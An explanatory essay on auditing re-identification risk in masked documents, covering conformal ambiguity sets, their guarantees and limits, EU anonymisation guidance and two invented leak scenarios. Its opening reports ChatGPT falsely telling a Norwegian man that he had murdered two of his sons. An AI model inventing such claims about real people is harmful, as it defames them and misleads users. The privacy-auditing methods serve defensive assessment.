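A model's confident error can hurt someone even when nobody is attacking the model. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. According to the complaint, nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But the answer was right that he has three sons and that his home town is Trondheim, which could make the false story more believable to anyone who knows him.

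In the complaint, noyb argues that the answer violates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway and requires personal data to be accurate. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, and suggests a fine. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerns a version of ChatGPT that has since been given web search (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that ChatGPT no longer produces the story. The Decoder could not reproduce it in ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and pointed out that Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. noyb's case page listed the complaint as still pending in November 2026, with the Irish authority now in charge.

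Holmen was asking ChatGPT about himself, so this was not a privacy attack, and nobody measured the model's confidence. The organisation's statement that ChatGPT "confidently" made up the story describes the tone of the answer. The case is evidence that a specific, wrong answer can do harm, but not that the harm is linked to a high confidence score.

Privacy attacks produce some wrong answers with high confidence scores. In AgentDoxx, more than half of the confident names for actors were wrong. A risk measure can leave out such errors. For example, d'Entremont and colleagues define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by the probability that it succeeds. They acknowledge that incorrect claims can also cause harm, but the 1,118 wrong matches in their search-data test did not affect whether the result stayed below their 0.47% limit.

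Wrong names need a separate count from right ones. If a single score added them together, a program that assigned names at random would look like the worst privacy attack, although it reveals nothing. The remedies can also conflict, since replacing true details with false ones prevents some correct identifications but may direct suspicion at somebody who happens to fit the false details. The count of wrong names also needs a note of what each person was wrongly linked to, because a false link to a film review does far less damage than a false link to a murder.

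### A list of candidates with a guarantee

A score for the top guess doesn't show how many other people the attacker still has to consider. To measure this, *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning an attack's scores into an ambiguity set, a list of candidates built to contain the true person with a chosen probability. The auditor needs some documents with known answers and proceeds as follows.

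1. Run the attack on $n$ documents with known answers, so that it gives every candidate a probability. The probabilities can come from the model itself, from similarity scores rescaled to add up to 1, or from the share of repeated answers that name each candidate.
2. For each document, add up the probabilities of the true person and of everyone the attack rates at least as likely. If the attack gives Ana 50%, Ben 30% and Cleo 20%, and the true person is Ben, the total is 0.8.
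3. Sort the $n$ totals from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. Here $\alpha$ is the chance of missing the true person that the auditor is willing to accept.
4. For a new document, compute the same total for every candidate, and keep those whose total is no higher than $\hat q$.

Suppose an auditor has nine solved letters and accepts a 20% chance of a miss. The nine totals are 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. Then $k$ = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth total, 0.92, is the threshold. On a new letter, the attack gives these probabilities.

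| Candidate | Probability | Total so far | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Eli | 25% | 0.75 | Yes |
| Farah | 15% | 0.90 | Yes |
| Gus | 7% | 0.97 | No |
| Hana | 3% | 1.00 | No |

The ambiguity set is Dana, Eli and Farah. For the true person $Y$ and the set $C$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr(Y \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

which is 80% here. It depends on exchangeability, meaning that the solved letters and the new one are so alike statistically that their order carries no information. The new letter's total is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The attack's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to work, which is the method's great advantage over reading the top score directly.

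The true person also has to be in the pool of candidates. If a share $\rho$ of the people are missing from the pool, the guarantee drops from $1-\alpha$ to $(1-\rho)(1-\alpha)$. For example, an 80% guarantee drops to 40% when half the patients are missing.

A very confident guess can produce an empty set. If the attack had given Dana 95%, Dana's total would have exceeded 0.92 and the set would have been empty. An empty set is therefore not a sign of safety. Huang and colleagues record how often sets are empty and count an empty set as a set of one when measuring leakage.

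The method was tested on 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and on a pool of 1,000 biographies. The target was 95% coverage, meaning that 95% of the sets should contain the true answer.

| Documents and attacker's information | Top-1 accuracy | Median set |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases, metadata only | 5.2% | 1,268 |
| Court cases, keywords | 97.3% | 1 |
| Court cases, keywords, searched with clues extracted by a model | 71.5% | 20 |
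| Biographies, searched with the full text | 36.2% | 264 |
| Biographies, searched with the text and clues from a Llama model | 42.0% | 189 |

An attacker who had only metadata about each case could not rule out anyone, but one who had keywords could usually trace the same documents to a single case. Huang and colleagues chose this collection as an easy one to attack. The model's clues made the attack on the court cases less accurate, probably because a short list of clues gives the search less text to match than the whole judgment does. The clues helped on the biographies, where the attack added them to the full text.

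The set's size also depends on how much certainty the auditor asks for. On a more heavily masked version of the court cases, the median set size was 19 at 99% certainty, 4 at 95% and 1 at 90%.

The biographies show that a large set can be misleading on its own. A typical set contained 264 of the 1,000 candidates, yet the attack's first guess was right 36.2% of the time. A set with 95% coverage has to be long enough to include people whom the attack ranks badly, and the attack's probabilities here were almost flat. The threshold was 0.277, so the 264 people shared at most 27.7% of the probability, about what they would have had if all candidates were equally likely. Even the top candidate therefore had less than 2%, and anyone who took that score literally would have dismissed a guess that was much more likely to be right.

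Huang and colleagues suggest that an organisation could withhold or further mask documents whose sets are below a minimum size. They compare this with the risk limit of 0.09 used by Ontario's privacy commissioner, which corresponds to a group of about 11 people. A set of 264 would easily meet that limit. They warn that one divided by the size of the set is not the probability of re-identification. These results show why a release rule should also include top-1 accuracy.

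A threshold can stop working when the attacker's information changes. In a test on blog authors, Huang and colleagues set the threshold for an attacker with ten known posts per author, then tested an attacker with one. Coverage was 83.5%, compared with 94.0% when the tested attacker also had ten. The weaker attacker ranked the true authors lower, so more of them fell outside the sets. With a better-informed attacker, the sets would probably still contain the right person but be longer than necessary, so the audit would understate the danger.

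Even when nothing changes, coverage holds only on average. Suppose the sets contain the right person for all of 900 ordinary documents but for only half of 100 unusual ones. Overall coverage is still the promised 95%. A 95% set with one name on it also doesn't mean that this person is 95% likely to be the right one. The guarantee applies to the success rate across all sets, and sets with a single name may be right more or less often than that. It doesn't give the probability that Dana is the right person, and nobody should use it to accuse her.

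### What European law asks

The GDPR covers information about people who have been or could be identified. Under its Recital 26, whether someone could be identified depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used", given objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. The recital doesn't mention the attacker's confidence. The EU's highest court has added that a means doesn't count if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in reality, for instance because identifying the person would take disproportionate effort or is against the law.

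The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this test to AI models. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining that data, by examining the model directly or by querying it, is insignificant for every person concerned, so a low average risk is not enough. The opinion sets no test of attacker confidence, but it recommends that developers document measures of how likely re-identification is. It also warns that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. Personal data extracted from a model can be accurate or inaccurate, according to the opinion, so a wrong answer about someone may still fall under the law.

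The 2026 draft guidelines mention confidence. The public could comment on them until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the result of an identification technique has to be close enough, and provide "a sufficiently high confidence in the circumstances at hand", for someone to distinguish people and treat them differently. The technique doesn't need perfect accuracy or absolute certainty. The draft gives no numerical threshold.

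The EDPB's guidance gives an example in which someone uses data about a large organisation's employees to infer their salaries. The inference succeeds for one employee, but whoever made it can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that the technique is not effective enough to count against the data's anonymity. The regulator is therefore arguing that low confidence protects people.

This protection is narrow, however. According to the same paragraph, a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. If the attack gave the correctly inferred salary a clearly higher score than the rest, the conclusion in the example would probably be reversed. The guidelines also recommend safety margins for attackers who become more capable, and predict that AI agents will make identification cheaper and faster. An organisation that relies on attackers being unsure will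 therefore have to keep testing whether attackers can tell which inferences are correct.

The guidelines' test for a technique is its ability to produce accurate results, so a technique that confidently named the wrong people would be weak evidence that the data were identifiable. Holmen's complaint relies instead on the GDPR's separate accuracy requirement.

### Two invented leaks

A sexual health clinic plans to publish 2,000 masked letters, one per patient. Before it does, an auditor who knows the patients' identities runs an attack that matches every letter to one of 10,000 public profiles. The pool includes profiles for 1,200 of the patients and none for the other 800, a split that reflects the auditor's best estimate of what a real attacker would face.

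The model names the right patient for 160 of the 2,000 letters, or 8%. Names picked at random would most likely all be wrong, so nearly all of the 160 correct names come from clues in the letters. The auditor had already set a confidence threshold of 90% using other letters. Of the 120 guesses above that threshold, 108 are right, which is a precision of 90% (95% interval: 83% to 94%).

An attacker could pick out those 108 patients today. Another 52 patients are correctly named among the 1,880 guesses below the threshold, but the attacker can't tell which of those guesses are right. The information is highly sensitive, since a letter may reveal an infection the patient has told nobody about.

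Suppose that checking a name against social media takes ten minutes and gives a definite answer. Checking the 120 high-scoring names takes 20 hours, or 11 minutes per patient found. Checking the other 1,880 takes 313 hours, or six hours per patient found. The 52 patients among those lower-scoring names each take about thirty times as long to find, which protects them, but perhaps not enough. In the search-data test, d'Entremont and colleagues judged that three hours and €105 per confirmed match would not realistically deter an attacker. At the same hourly rate, six hours would cost about €210.

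The 12 wrong names above the threshold belong to people the attack confidently links to a clinic they may never have visited. If someone published the full list unchecked, 1,840 of its entries would be wrong.

In another example, a shop publishes 2,000 product reviews under its customers' names. An attacker tries to guess whether each customer owns a car, and 80% of the customers do.

| | Clinic letters | Shop reviews |
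|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 20% | 85% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 8% | 82% |
| Accuracy of a baseline guess | About 0% | 80% |
| Guesses above the 90% threshold | 120 | 1,000 |
| Precision above the threshold | 90% | 84% |
| Right guesses above the threshold, beyond the baseline | 108 | 40 |
| Wrong guesses above the threshold | 12 | 160 |
| What a right guess reveals | Treatment at a sexual health clinic | Car ownership |
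| What a wrong guess alleges | The same, about the wrong person | Owning a car, or not owning one |
| Ease of checking | Ten minutes per name | Often visible from the street |

The letters are the more serious leak, although the reviews look four times as serious when judged by mean confidence and ten times as serious when judged by raw accuracy. The letters expose 108 patients whom nobody could have named otherwise. Assuming that every customer owned a car would be almost as accurate as the attack on the reviews, and a mistake about car ownership rarely hurts anyone.

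Mean confidence would also mislead the clinic about how to fix the problem. The 120 high scores average 95% and the other 1,880 average 15%. If more masking cut the low scores to 5% and left the high ones unchanged, mean confidence would fall from 20% to 10%, but the same 108 patients would be just as exposed. Withholding the 120 high-scoring letters would lower the mean only to 15%, but it would keep those 108 patients' letters from the attacker.
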